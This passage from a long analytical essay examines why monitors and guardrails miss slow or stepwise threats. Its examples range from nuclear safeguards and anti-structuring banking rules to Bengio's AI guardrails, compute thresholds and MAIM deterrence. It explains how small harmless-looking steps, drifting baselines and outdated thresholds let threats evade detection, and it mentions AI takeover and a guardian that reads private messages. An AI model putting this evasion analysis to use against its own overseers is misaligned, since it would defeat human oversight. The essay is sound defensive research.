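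In its safeguards glossary, the agency distinguishes two ways of taking that much. In an *abrupt* diversion, a state removes a significant quantity in a single action. In a *protracted* diversion, it removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over one accounting period. The timeliness component of the agency's inspection goal requires periodic checks for abrupt diversion. To address protracted diversion, the quantity component requires inspectors to be able to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over the whole accounting period, which is usually a year according to FDD (2017), a Washington think tank publication.

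How often inspectors must check depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA puts this "conversion time" at seven to ten days for plutonium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) gives one of the resulting goals, which is to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium within 90 days. This is the kind of lead-time condition the dilemma relies on. The inspectors work backwards from the harm to set a deadline, then turn it into an ordinary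 schedule of visits.

The timeliness component covers only abrupt diversion, which leaves a gap for slow diversion. Suppose a state removes plutonium oxide in small amounts and reaches 8 kilograms two months before the annual accounts close. By the IAEA's estimates, it could turn the oxide into finished metal parts within three weeks. Other checks might catch the diversion, but the annual balance would come too late. FDD reports that in its overall evaluations the IAEA in practice put more emphasis on the quantity component, because quantity mattered more to its conclusions about diversion. That emphasis would be wrong for a guardian that must stop a theft rather than report it.

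### One long test or twelve short ones

Plants that process nuclear material as powder or liquid cannot count it piece by piece. They weigh it and calculate the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

With perfect measurements and no theft, material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero. Measurement errors mean it rarely is, and the IAEA lists hiding a theft inside MUF as a known method of concealment. Inspectors must choose how often to test for such a theft. *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (Avenhaus and Jaech, 1981) examines this choice, and a simplified calculation shows its consequences.

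Suppose each monthly balance has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, and the inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of at least one false accusation a year. A thief takes 8 kilograms in twelve equal parts of about 0.67 kilograms.

If the inspectors test once, on the total for the year, the errors partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is √12 ≈ 3.5 kilograms, so the theft is 8/3.5 ≈ 2.3 standard deviations above zero. With the alarm set at 1.64 standard deviations, which gives the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, they catch the thief about 75 per cent of the time. If they instead run twelve monthly tests and ignore the total, they have to divide the 5 per cent among the tests. This raises each month's alarm level to about 2.63 standard deviations, while each month's theft is 0.67 standard deviations. They then have about a 2.5 per cent chance of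 catching the thief in any given month, and about a 26 per cent chance over the year.

In a real plant, the single test has an even greater advantage. The closing stock for May is also the opening stock for June, so an error in weighing it creates an apparent shortage in one month and an equal surplus in the next, and the two cancel out in the annual total.

If the thief takes all 8 kilograms in March, the monthly test is almost certain to catch it that month. The annual test has a 75 per cent chance of catching it, and the inspectors have to wait until the end of the year. Spreading the theft out therefore helps the thief only against monthly tests. An inspector who cares only about catching the thief eventually should prefer the single annual test. *Game-Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Zamir, 1993) begins with a model of this situation, in which the time of detection is unimportant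 and the operator must fix a plan of diversion at the start. Once timing matters, the inspectors have a reason to run both kinds of test. If they allow a 2.5 per cent chance of a false accusation from the annual test and another 2.5 per cent from the monthly tests, they still catch the slow thief at least 64 per cent of the time and the fast one almost always.

A CUSUM is a compromise between the two, because it adds up evidence over many months but can raise an alarm in any of them. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) proposes one for nuclear facilities, with separate totals for duration and power data and an alarm as soon as either total passes its limit. The method is attractive there mainly because it "does not forget its change history". Its weakness is that inspectors must estimate in advance what the data will look like once a diversion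 has begun. Choosing k implicitly requires the same estimate, since k depends on the size of the shift they expect.

Inspectors can also use simple physical records as part of their memory when the things that matter can be counted and locked up. At power reactors, fuel comes as separate items, so inspectors count the items and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. An unbroken seal shows that nobody has opened the container since the last inspection. The safeguards experts interviewed for *Nu Tools* (2021), a study of possible uses for neutrino detectors, thought these methods were enough and saw no benefit in continuously measuring reactor power or fuel use, especially given the cost.

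### When the normal level moves

All these calculations assume that somebody knows the normal level and keeps it fixed. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page by SigmaXL, another software maker, says this is unlikely in practice. As companies grow and seasons change, an alarm with a fixed normal level would soon go off constantly for innocent reasons. To avoid this, designers often recalculate the normal level from recent data, which creates a new way to miss a slow threat.

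Suppose a guardian watches the electricity use of a data centre and compares each day with the average of the previous 30. The use rises by 0.02σ a day. Those 30 days are on average 15.5 days in the past, so once the rise has lasted 30 days, each new reading is 15.5 × 0.02 = 0.31σ above the average, apart from random scatter. The gap stays at 0.31σ for as long as the rise continues, even after two years, when the data centre uses 14.6σ more electricity than at the start.

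Adding a CUSUM doesn't help, because 0.31 is less than the allowance of 0.5 and the total keeps falling back to zero. If the guardian had kept the original level, the same CUSUM would have gone off on about day 47, when use was less than 1σ above the starting point. A guardian therefore needs to remember the original level as well as how far recent readings have strayed from it.

In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a human version, which he called shifting baseline syndrome. Each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the natural level and measured losses from there. A stock could shrink for a century while every generation recorded only a modest decline.

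A longer window reduces the problem. If the guardian compares each day with the previous 365 days, the gap in the data-centre example settles at 183 × 0.02 ≈ 3.7σ, large enough for even a Shewhart chart to detect. But a rise ten times slower would still go undetected. The safest course is probably to keep several baselines, including one that never moves, and have someone examine the cases where they give different results. Most of those cases will be legitimate growth, so a guardian that treated each one as a threat would raise too many false alarms.

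### What no record contains

Memory helps only if someone measures a quantity that the threat changes. For a long time, the IAEA focused mainly on nuclear material at sites that states had declared to it. It then discovered undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations in some states that had agreed to comprehensive inspections. No test of the declared accounts, however many years of records it used, would have found material that had never been entered in them.

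Misuse can go undetected at declared sites too. According to *Nu Tools*, there are documented cases in which a state misused a research reactor and the IAEA's safeguards did not detect it. In the agency's example of misuse, an operator puts undeclared uranium into a reactor, leaves it there until some of it has turned into plutonium, and removes it. The accounts for the declared fuel can balance throughout.

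One alternative, proposed in *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution*, is to count antineutrinos, particles that a running reactor gives off, and track how the count changes over a whole fuel cycle. This method also depends on memory, because it compares counts over time. The paper shows that the method is sensitive to unusual operation rather than to diversion itself, and inspectors would have to combine it with their other checks.

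The IAEA responded to its discoveries in the 1990s mainly by looking in more places. It began to consider each state's nuclear activities as a whole and to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement that gave it wider access. It could widen its search because it already knew which materials and equipment a nuclear weapon requires. A guardian facing a danger that nobody had thought to measure would not know where else to look.

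## Small steps, each harmless alone

A guardian can have a record of every relevant event and still miss a threat if it doesn't identify which records belong together. This can happen with stepwise threats such as the power cut, where a crew disconnects a backup line, a technician mutes an alarm and a manager moves the most experienced operator, perhaps all in one afternoon. A CUSUM chart wouldn't help because it adds up readings of a single quantity, and no quantity is drifting here. Somebody has to notice that entries in a maintenance log, an alarm log and a staff roster all concern the same evening.

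Some threats build slowly, in separate steps. The rival's monthly chip orders were fairly easy to connect because one company kept buying the same product. If twelve subsidiaries place the orders instead, the guardian has to remember the orders and work out that the subsidiaries have one owner.

### Salami tactics

Students of military strategy call aggression in small steps "salami tactics". According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article on how states expand, the term goes back at least to the late 1940s. The Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami".

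In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling says a child must have invented the tactic of small steps. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. If nobody objects, he stands up, since no more of him is in the water than before. Then he wades about without going deeper. Next he goes a little deeper, arguing that it all averages out, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

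Schelling thinks the tactic works because most commitments are vague in their details. A government that has promised to defend a border won't start a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across it. The promise doesn't apply below some level of trespass, and usually nobody knows exactly where that level is. An opponent can therefore stop a convoy or fly over the border, and call it an accident if anyone resists. If nobody does, the opponent has a precedent and does it again on a larger scale. When the acts differ only in scale, the intrusion can grow "by imperceptible degrees" without triggering the promised response.

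The tactic sometimes fails. Schelling suggests that the Korean War may have begun as an incident that the attackers hoped was too small for the United States to answer. He also suggests that a country unable to say exactly where its line is can defend itself by getting a reputation for reacting unpredictably to small trespasses. If a guardian has a 5 per cent chance of reacting to each small step, an opponent who needs 20 steps has about a 64 per cent chance of meeting at least one reaction. But the guardian would also react to 5 per cent of honest maintenance crews.

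The parents in Schelling's story can see every step and know that the same child is taking them, so they only have to decide when to object. Even a defender who sees every step may have reasons to keep conceding. In the power cut, the guardian first has to recognize that three people's actions form a single threat.

### Why a strict limit on each act is not enough

A natural design for a guardian is a filter that estimates the chance that a proposed act will lead to disaster and blocks the act if the chance is too high. Suppose the filter lets through anything with a chance of 0.1 per cent or less. If each of n independent acts carries a risk h, the chance of at least one disaster is

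1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

With h at 0.1 per cent, this grows quickly:

| Number of acts | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents, with n as the number of steps an agent takes before anyone reviews its work. The paper warns that h, the risk per act, is hard to estimate because harmful actions are rare, which leaves few past cases to learn from, and because an adversary will try to make any estimate from past cases wrong. If h is estimated at 0.1 per cent but is really 1 per cent, at least one disaster in 1,000 acts is almost certain.

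The designers could keep the total risk over 1,000 acts to 1 per cent by lowering the limit for each act to about 0.001 per cent. But over 100,000 acts, the total would climb back to 63 per cent. A better method is to keep a running total of the risks and stop when it reaches 1 per cent. This works because the chance of at least one disaster can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, even if the acts are not independent. The filter would have to remember only the running total. Someone must also decide what happens once the total reaches 1 per cent, because from then on the filter would block acts that are almost certainly safe.

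A running total of risk still fails if each act adds nothing to it. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a tree will fall on the main power line this evening. If the backup line is in service, it will carry the power. If it isn't, the operator has a few minutes to reroute the power. The alarm would alert any operator, and the experienced operator would notice the problem even without it. The region therefore goes dark only if the backup line is out of service, the alarm is off and the experienced operator is away, which requires the crew, the technician and the manager all to have acted. On an otherwise normal evening, any one or two of their acts would add no risk, but all three together would add a 5 per cent risk of a blackout.

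A filter that compares each act with a normal evening estimates zero risk for all three acts, for a total of zero. Lowering the risk limit to one in a billion would make no difference. The only stricter rule left is to block even acts with zero estimated risk, which would block every act.

The filter does much better if it judges each act against the actual state of the grid. Its estimates are then 0, 0 and 5 per cent, and it blocks the third act. It needs no archive for this, as long as it can detect that the line is down and the alarm is off. But it always blocks whoever acts last, even if they did nothing unusual, and it fails if it cannot block the last step.

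Suppose the experienced operator falls ill. No filter can forbid that, so the guardian has to stop an earlier step, while the present risk is still zero. It can do this if it forecasts what may happen over the next few hours. With the backup line already out of service and a 10 per cent chance that the operator will be absent, muting the alarm carries a risk of 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent. That is above the limit of 0.1 per cent, so the filter blocks that step.

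### A guardrail for AI agents

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and several groups of co-authors have been designing a filter of this kind, which they call a guardrail. It checks the actions an AI agent proposes and can reject them.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, start from the problem that nobody knows the true chance of harm, because many theories about the world fit the available data. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. Anyone who goes by the most pessimistic member can be sure that the real risk is no higher. Some theories fit the data much better than others, however, so the guardrail listens only to the plausible ones. In the version for changing conditions, it rejects an action if

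max P(harm | past observations, theory, action) > C

where the maximum runs over the plausible theories and C is the limit.

To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a fraction α (alpha) of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Suppose alpha is 0.1 and four theories have probabilities of 60, 30, 8 and 2 per cent. The guardrail keeps the first two. It drops the third, which has 8 of the first 98 points, less than a tenth, and it drops the fourth for the same reason. If the fourth theory is the only one that predicts three ordinary acts will combine into a blackout, the guardrail doesn't take that prediction into account. Lowering alpha to 0.02 would bring the theory back, but in the researchers' experiment, guardrails with a very low alpha rejected almost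 everything.

The experiment used a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. An agent pulled one lever at a time and learned which ones paid well. Each game lasted up to 25 turns, but if a single payout went above a certain level, the machine exploded, killing the agent and ending the game. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail. One guardrail was given the true theory, so its risk estimates were perfect. It prevented almost all deaths when the limit C was low, but the agent often died when C was 10 per cent. Even with perfect estimates, risks accumulate if the guardrail judges each action separately. If every action carried a 10 per cent risk, the chance of dying over 25 turns would be about 93 per cent.

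In this experiment, harm means an explosion on the next turn, and the paper's worked example also counts only harm in the next state of the world. But the general method doesn't fix a time period, because harm can be any yes-or-no event whose probability the theories can estimate. A designer could choose "a blackout this evening" or "a takeover within ten years".

The estimate takes earlier acts into account because they are among the past observations, which help show which theory is right and may also directly affect the chance of harm. But the guardrail keeps no running total of risk, and C is the same on turn 25 as on turn 1.

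So this guardrail could prevent the blackout if it observed what the crew and the technician did, a plausible theory connected their actions, and the designers counted harm over the whole evening. If they counted harm only at the next step, caution about theories would not help. The tree may not fall for another six hours, so the immediate risk would be zero even under the most pessimistic theory.

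### A guardrail without memory

The following year, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a larger system called Scientist AI. It would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail that blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a limit. The researchers mention that it could assess long-term harm but do not specify a time period.

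The researchers want Scientist AI to have no memory between questions. Each question goes to a "fresh instance" of the system, so the same question always gets the same answer. They worry that a lasting memory could let the system build a picture of its situation and develop hidden goals. They also explain that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question, which they are trying to avoid.

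A guardrail against stepwise threats needs something similar, because it has to know about the line and the alarm to judge the manager's request. Ordinary software could keep a log and add it to each question, so the AI itself would still have no memory. But if the guardrail approved the earlier acts, the log also records the guardrail's own answers. The danger seems small for a power grid, because the system could learn little about itself from a list of switched-off equipment. It would be larger for a guardian whose log covered most of what happens in the world, including how people respond to the guardian.

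More recently, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) addressed accumulation directly in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They let the guardrail's context optionally include a history of past questions. They set one limit for each answer the system releases and another for the whole series. They acknowledge that many acceptable answers could add up to a larger effect, so designers must check or assume that the series stays within its limit. They mention dividing the overall limit among a fixed number of answers as one option. They leave several other methods, including some for accumulating risk as the system runs, to future work.

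The paper's main safety argument, which addresses a different problem, is that training is unlikely to produce a guardrail whose mistakes all favour the same disaster. For example, for a chatbot to seriously harm 100 users by gradually influencing each of them over 100 critical turns, the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1 per cent of possible guardrails made any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This number is only an illustration, and the paper's theorem does not assume independence.

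That offers some reassurance about a faulty guardrail, but much less about an opponent who chooses steps that a guardrail correctly classifies as harmless. The researchers exclude deliberate misuse from their claims. In 2026, AI developers began to monitor sequences of actions as well as single ones.

### How banks add up cash

Banks have had to connect small steps for decades. In the United States, a bank must report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Anyone could avoid a report by making two smaller deposits, so the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and that the cash paid in or the cash paid out totals more than $10,000 in one business day. Deposits made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday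 count towards the next business day.

The rule depends on who has the records. The current version of eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* counts all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution, along with any facility that keeps records of their transactions. If a customer pays $6,000 into each of two branches on the same day, and the bank knows about both deposits, they count as one deposit of $12,000. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Reporting Aggregation* deals with a similar case at a money-transfer company. A customer gives cash to one of the company's agents and then gives $7,000 to another on the same day, for the same recipient. Neither agent knows about the other transaction, so only the company, which knows about both, can add them up.

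Whether transactions are added together also depends on who the customer is. In another case, a bank asked FinCEN how to treat cash deposited in several of one customer's accounts on the same day, including $9,000 for his wholesale food business. The accounts had different numbers and purposes, but the rule concerns the person behind the transactions. A guardian that watched chip orders would likewise have to link orders from subsidiaries of the same company, which would be harder because corporate ownership can be complicated.

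The rule adds up transactions only within a single day, so a shop that pays in $9,000 every business day will deposit $2.25 million in 250 days without triggering a report. The law addresses this gap by making it an offence to structure transactions to evade a report. This offence has no one-day limit, but somebody has to judge the shopkeeper's purpose. The same deposits could come from splitting up a large sum to avoid attention or from selling $9,000 worth of food a day.

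False reports are therefore hard to avoid. Suppose 100 of a bank's million customers are splitting deposits illegally, and a program catches 99 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would produce 99 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones. A bank can tolerate the false reports because a report only sends information to the government. But a guardian that blocked every customer it flagged would do a lot of damage.

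Money is also an unusually easy case because dollar amounts can be added together, while a backup line, a muted alarm and a change of shift can't.

### Steps that nobody coordinates

The offence of splitting deposits involves a planner, but some of the most worrying stepwise threats may have none. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the main systems of society through ordinary, incremental progress in AI, without a sudden breakthrough or an openly hostile machine. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one possible route, in which AI becomes more capable, businesses use it more widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually many cannot afford basic necessities. This happens without any one agent causing it or any one event marking when it occurs.

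The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). On the usual "decisive" view, an AI catastrophe is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. On her "accumulative" view, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions might include disinformation, cyberattacks and a loss of trust in institutions. Unlike the technician's act, each one is harmful, but none threatens civilisation alone.

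Her account has the same structure as the power cut, with the trigger in place of the falling tree. This suggests a guardian could help without working out who did what, by measuring how much resilience is left and raising an alarm when too little remains. A grid operator might do this by counting the working backup lines, but the resilience of a democracy is harder to measure.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both accounts, pointing out that such scenarios combine gradual human disempowerment with an assumption of uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled or societies reacted along the way, the steps might never add up to disempowerment.

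If the accounts are right, a guardian needs more than better records to stop harm that builds up in small steps. Suppose it knows that a million companies are each about to replace an accountant with an AI system, and that together these decisions will leave people with less control over the economy. No single company is responsible, and blocking any one of them would achieve almost nothing. If the guardian blocked them all, it would be setting economic policy, and leaving that decision to a machine would further reduce people's influence.

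### What it takes to connect the steps

To catch a stepwise threat, a guardian needs to know who is behind each act, unless the acts are dangerous no matter who performs them. It needs records from different places in a form it can compare. It also needs a model of which acts combine to do harm, because otherwise coincidences will overwhelm it.

Suppose a power company logs 1,000 acts a day. These form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. If the guardian checked every group of three and raised a false alarm for only one in a million, it would raise about 166 false alarms a day. Now suppose it knows that the dangerous combination is a line out of service, a muted alarm and a change of shift. If the day's log contains 10 lines out of service, 20 muted alarms and 30 changes of shift, the guardian has only 10 × 20 × 30 = 6,000 groups to check. At the same error rate, it would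 raise about two false alarms a year.

The first two requirements are the ones that take away people's privacy. A power company already has its own maintenance log and staff roster. A guardian looking for unknown plotters who use ordinary materials would need to know who bought those materials, and to combine records that shops, banks and employers now keep apart. The guardian in the laboratory story did this when it began collecting records of who bought equipment and then read private messages.

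Even a guardian whose objective covers only today has reason to use any surveillance network that already exists, so a short objective horizon doesn't prevent this. The designers would have to separately limit its access to records.

They can delete records after a fixed time, but an opponent may wait longer than that between steps. They can also leave the records where they are and let the guardian ask narrow questions, such as whether any backup line is out of service tonight, without giving it the staff files. And if a disaster needs several ingredients, the guardian may only have to control one of them. In the example, a rule that nobody may mute the alarm would prevent the blackout without any information about crews or shifts. Nuclear inspectors can likewise concentrate on a few materials that every bomb requires.

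All of this depends on somebody having worked out the dangerous combination beforehand. If nobody has, the designers don't know which ingredient to guard, which questions to ask, or which records are safe to delete.

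## A rival's gradual build-up: seen in time but never urgent

A guardian may do nothing even if it has kept every record, traced the twelve subsidiaries to their owner and worked out what the rival is building. Stopping the rival would certainly cause trouble this month, while the harm from the rival is still some way off. The guardian will face much the same choice next month.

### What waiting costs

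In an invented example, a rival's AI project will do 1,000 units of harm in month 24. The guardian could stop it today at a loss of 10 units, perhaps by getting an export licence refused. The loss from stopping it grows by 20 per cent a month as the rival gains customers, political allies and spare data centres.

| Month | Cost of stopping the project |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 30 |
| 12 | 89 |
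| 16 | 185 |
| 18 | 266 |
| 23 | 662 |

A guardian with a six-month objective horizon gives no weight to month 24 until month 18. In month 17 it compares a cost of 222 with a benefit of zero and does nothing. In month 18 it compares a cost of 266, almost 27 times the cost at the start, with a benefit of 1,000 and acts. If intervention stops working in month 17, perhaps because the rival can then run its system from hidden sites, the guardian fails even though its forecast was right all along. Under the lead-time condition, it would have needed a horizon of at least eight months.

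A discount factor cuts the future off less sharply, and with gamma at 0.9 a month the guardian would spend the 10 units at once. With gamma at 0.8, the harm in month 24 counts as only 5 units today. The guardian also has a reason to wait, because the 12 units needed next month count as 9.6 today. Whenever gamma is below 1/1.2, or about 0.83, acting next month counts as a smaller sacrifice than acting now. By month 16, the last month in which intervention works, it takes 185 units and the harm still counts as only 168. The guardian gives the disaster some weight throughout those 16 months, but stopping it never seems worthwhile.

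### An alarm level that goes out of date

Designers could replace the guardian's calculation with a fixed rule, such as "step in when anyone trains an AI system with more than a certain amount of computation". Researchers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. But better methods keep reducing the number of operations needed for a given ability.

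Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI cite a historical trend in which the number of operations a given system needs falls 3-fold each year. One estimate from December 2025 is about 6-fold a year, and another is 16- to 60-fold. Suppose a dangerous system needs 10²⁶ operations today, and the designers cautiously set the alarm at a tenth of that, 10²⁵. If efficiency improves r-fold a year, the system will need 10²⁶/rᵗ operations after t years.

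| Yearly improvement | Operations needed in three years | Time until the system needs less than 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10²² | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months |

The highest rates may not last for three years, but even at the lowest rate, a rival could train the dangerous system after 25 months without setting off the alarm. The guardian missed the gradual rise in the data centre's electricity use because it kept moving its baseline. Here it makes the opposite mistake by keeping its alarm threshold fixed while the danger falls below it.

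Some proposed treaties allow for this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require official approval for those above 10²². The upper limit is slightly below what developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. The drafters chose it partly as a buffer against better methods, but at a 3-fold improvement per year, making the limit ten times lower offsets only about two years of progress.

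The draft also lets the head of a technical body change the limits immediately if inaction poses a security risk. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless an Executive Council approves it, and the council's first members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. The technical body can also propose slower changes, subject to the same vetoes. The emergency power seems well suited to a sudden discovery, but with a steady decline, either government could say each year that the case for a lower limit was not yet pressing.

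Lower limits are also harder to enforce. The draft requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, or two years to perform 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues point out that if methods improve 3-fold a year, the largest unmonitored group must shrink by the same factor, to about five chips after one year and less than one after three. Eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous, and the researchers doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

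They would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, though they call this controversial and normally a bad idea. They argue for it partly because progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. If a guardian lowered its limit on a fixed schedule, such a jump would leave the limit too high. The limit would also become less accurate over time if the guardian's designers had misjudged the trend. For example, a limit that falls 3-fold a year while methods improve 6-fold is eight times too high after three years.

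The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a much higher starting cap on training, 10²⁷ operations, in *Example implementation of a gate closure*, an appendix to his essay *Keep the Future Human*. An international agency could lower the cap to compensate for better methods or raise it if developers could guarantee safety. Under either plan, somebody has to keep judging how dangerous a given amount of computation has become.

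### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before the rival gained sole control of a superintelligence, because the rival could then dominate everyone else. If each state expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the nuclear age. They say they are describing a dynamic that may soon exist, not calling for attacks.

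A state might escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against things unrelated to AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that today's projects are easy targets because the largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation, MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds.

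Each state in this arrangement does part of a guardian's job, watching for one kind of danger and having to decide when to act.

### The missing moment

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney object that there is no obvious time to make this decision. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a country can approach superintelligence gradually, and they ask what level of development would be too much. They call this a "salami slicing problem". In a later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives the example that the United States could slowly add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs without China ever seeing a clear jump that called for a response.

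Hendrycks suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) replies that this is about as late as anyone could react. AI already speeds up researchers' work, and the essay expects the speed-up to grow smoothly. Drawing the line earlier is also hard, because developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow considerably after its main training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a large training run might be fairly easy to sabotage, but foreign governments could have little warning if a small amount of further training on an existing model were enough.

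MIRI also finds the plan circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to win the right to inspect each other's projects. But the threat only works if a state can already tell when its rival has crossed the line, and the state may need inspections to tell.

In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that a state that noticed a rival's build-up would be greatly tempted to pretend that nothing important was happening. He points out that North Korea and other states built nuclear weapons after betting, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop them, and that a nuclear bomb is much easier to define than superintelligence.

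Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. States can also explain their concerns as events unfold, and if talks fail, they can use a small act of sabotage to show the other side that it has gone too far. They say that in most projections the recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it. If it were faster, states could draw earlier lines, supported by inspections.

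The appeal to ambiguity, which resembles Schelling's advice about small trespasses, is stronger than the critics allow. If the chance of a reaction shrinks in proportion to the step, an opponent gains nothing by taking smaller steps, because halving each step means taking twice as many. But a government may ignore small steps altogether, and then an opponent who takes small enough steps is safe. Mowshowitz's example suggests that governments sometimes behave this way, even with nuclear weapons.

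If AI does some share of research tasks instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, automating half the tasks makes research twice as fast, automating 90 per cent makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99 per cent makes it a hundred times as fast. So the share can rise smoothly while the speed rises steeply towards the end. This supports Hendrycks's view that rivals would notice something during a recursion, but also MIRI's view that a line at full automation comes very late.

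### How much sabotage can achieve

Even a well-timed attack could fail. According to MIRI's essay, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If an attack corrupts a training run, developers can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In the war games the essay's author had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never stopped it.

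*Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that deterrence is more likely to slow AI progress than to halt it for good. It also warns that projects could become resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, leaving missile strikes as the only threat, a situation it calls dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might carry on, but say the threats would still be useful because the rival would have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres, and might choose less risky methods. If it fortified everything and refused to negotiate, other states would at least know its intentions. By then, though, the easy options might be gone, as they are late in the rising-cost example.

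Delaney splits the prediction into three claims, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He sees about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he sees about a 60 per cent chance that China will delay American work by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happens, about a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims hold. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show how a prediction can be unlikely even when each step is fairly likely.

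MIRI suggests moving the line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can see factories and large buildings more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. But with an earlier line, the world gives up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and a state has to act against something still harmless.

### Whether foresight helps

A guardian with a long horizon may not fully solve the problem of short-sighted governments. A longer horizon would be enough for the guardian that looked only six months ahead, but that guardian knew for certain that the project was harmful. If it gave full weight to the next two years, it would accept a loss of 10 units in month 0 and end the threat.

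Suppose instead that the guardian thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of the 1,000 units of harm and a 95 per cent chance that the project is innocent. The expected harm is 50, so a guardian that doesn't discount the future could justify stopping the project today at a loss of 10. But if it expects to learn the truth in month 6, it does better to wait. Stopping the project will then mean a loss of 30, but the guardian will stop it only if it is hostile, so the expected loss is 5 per cent of 30, or 1.5. If the evidence is still unclear in month 6 but looks likely to improve by month 9, the guardian waits again for the same reason. If the evidence still hasn't improved in month 9, stopping the project would mean a loss of 52, which is more than the expected harm of 50, so the guardian can no longer justify acting. Each decision was reasonable, and a rival who understood the reasoning would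 try to keep the evidence unclear.

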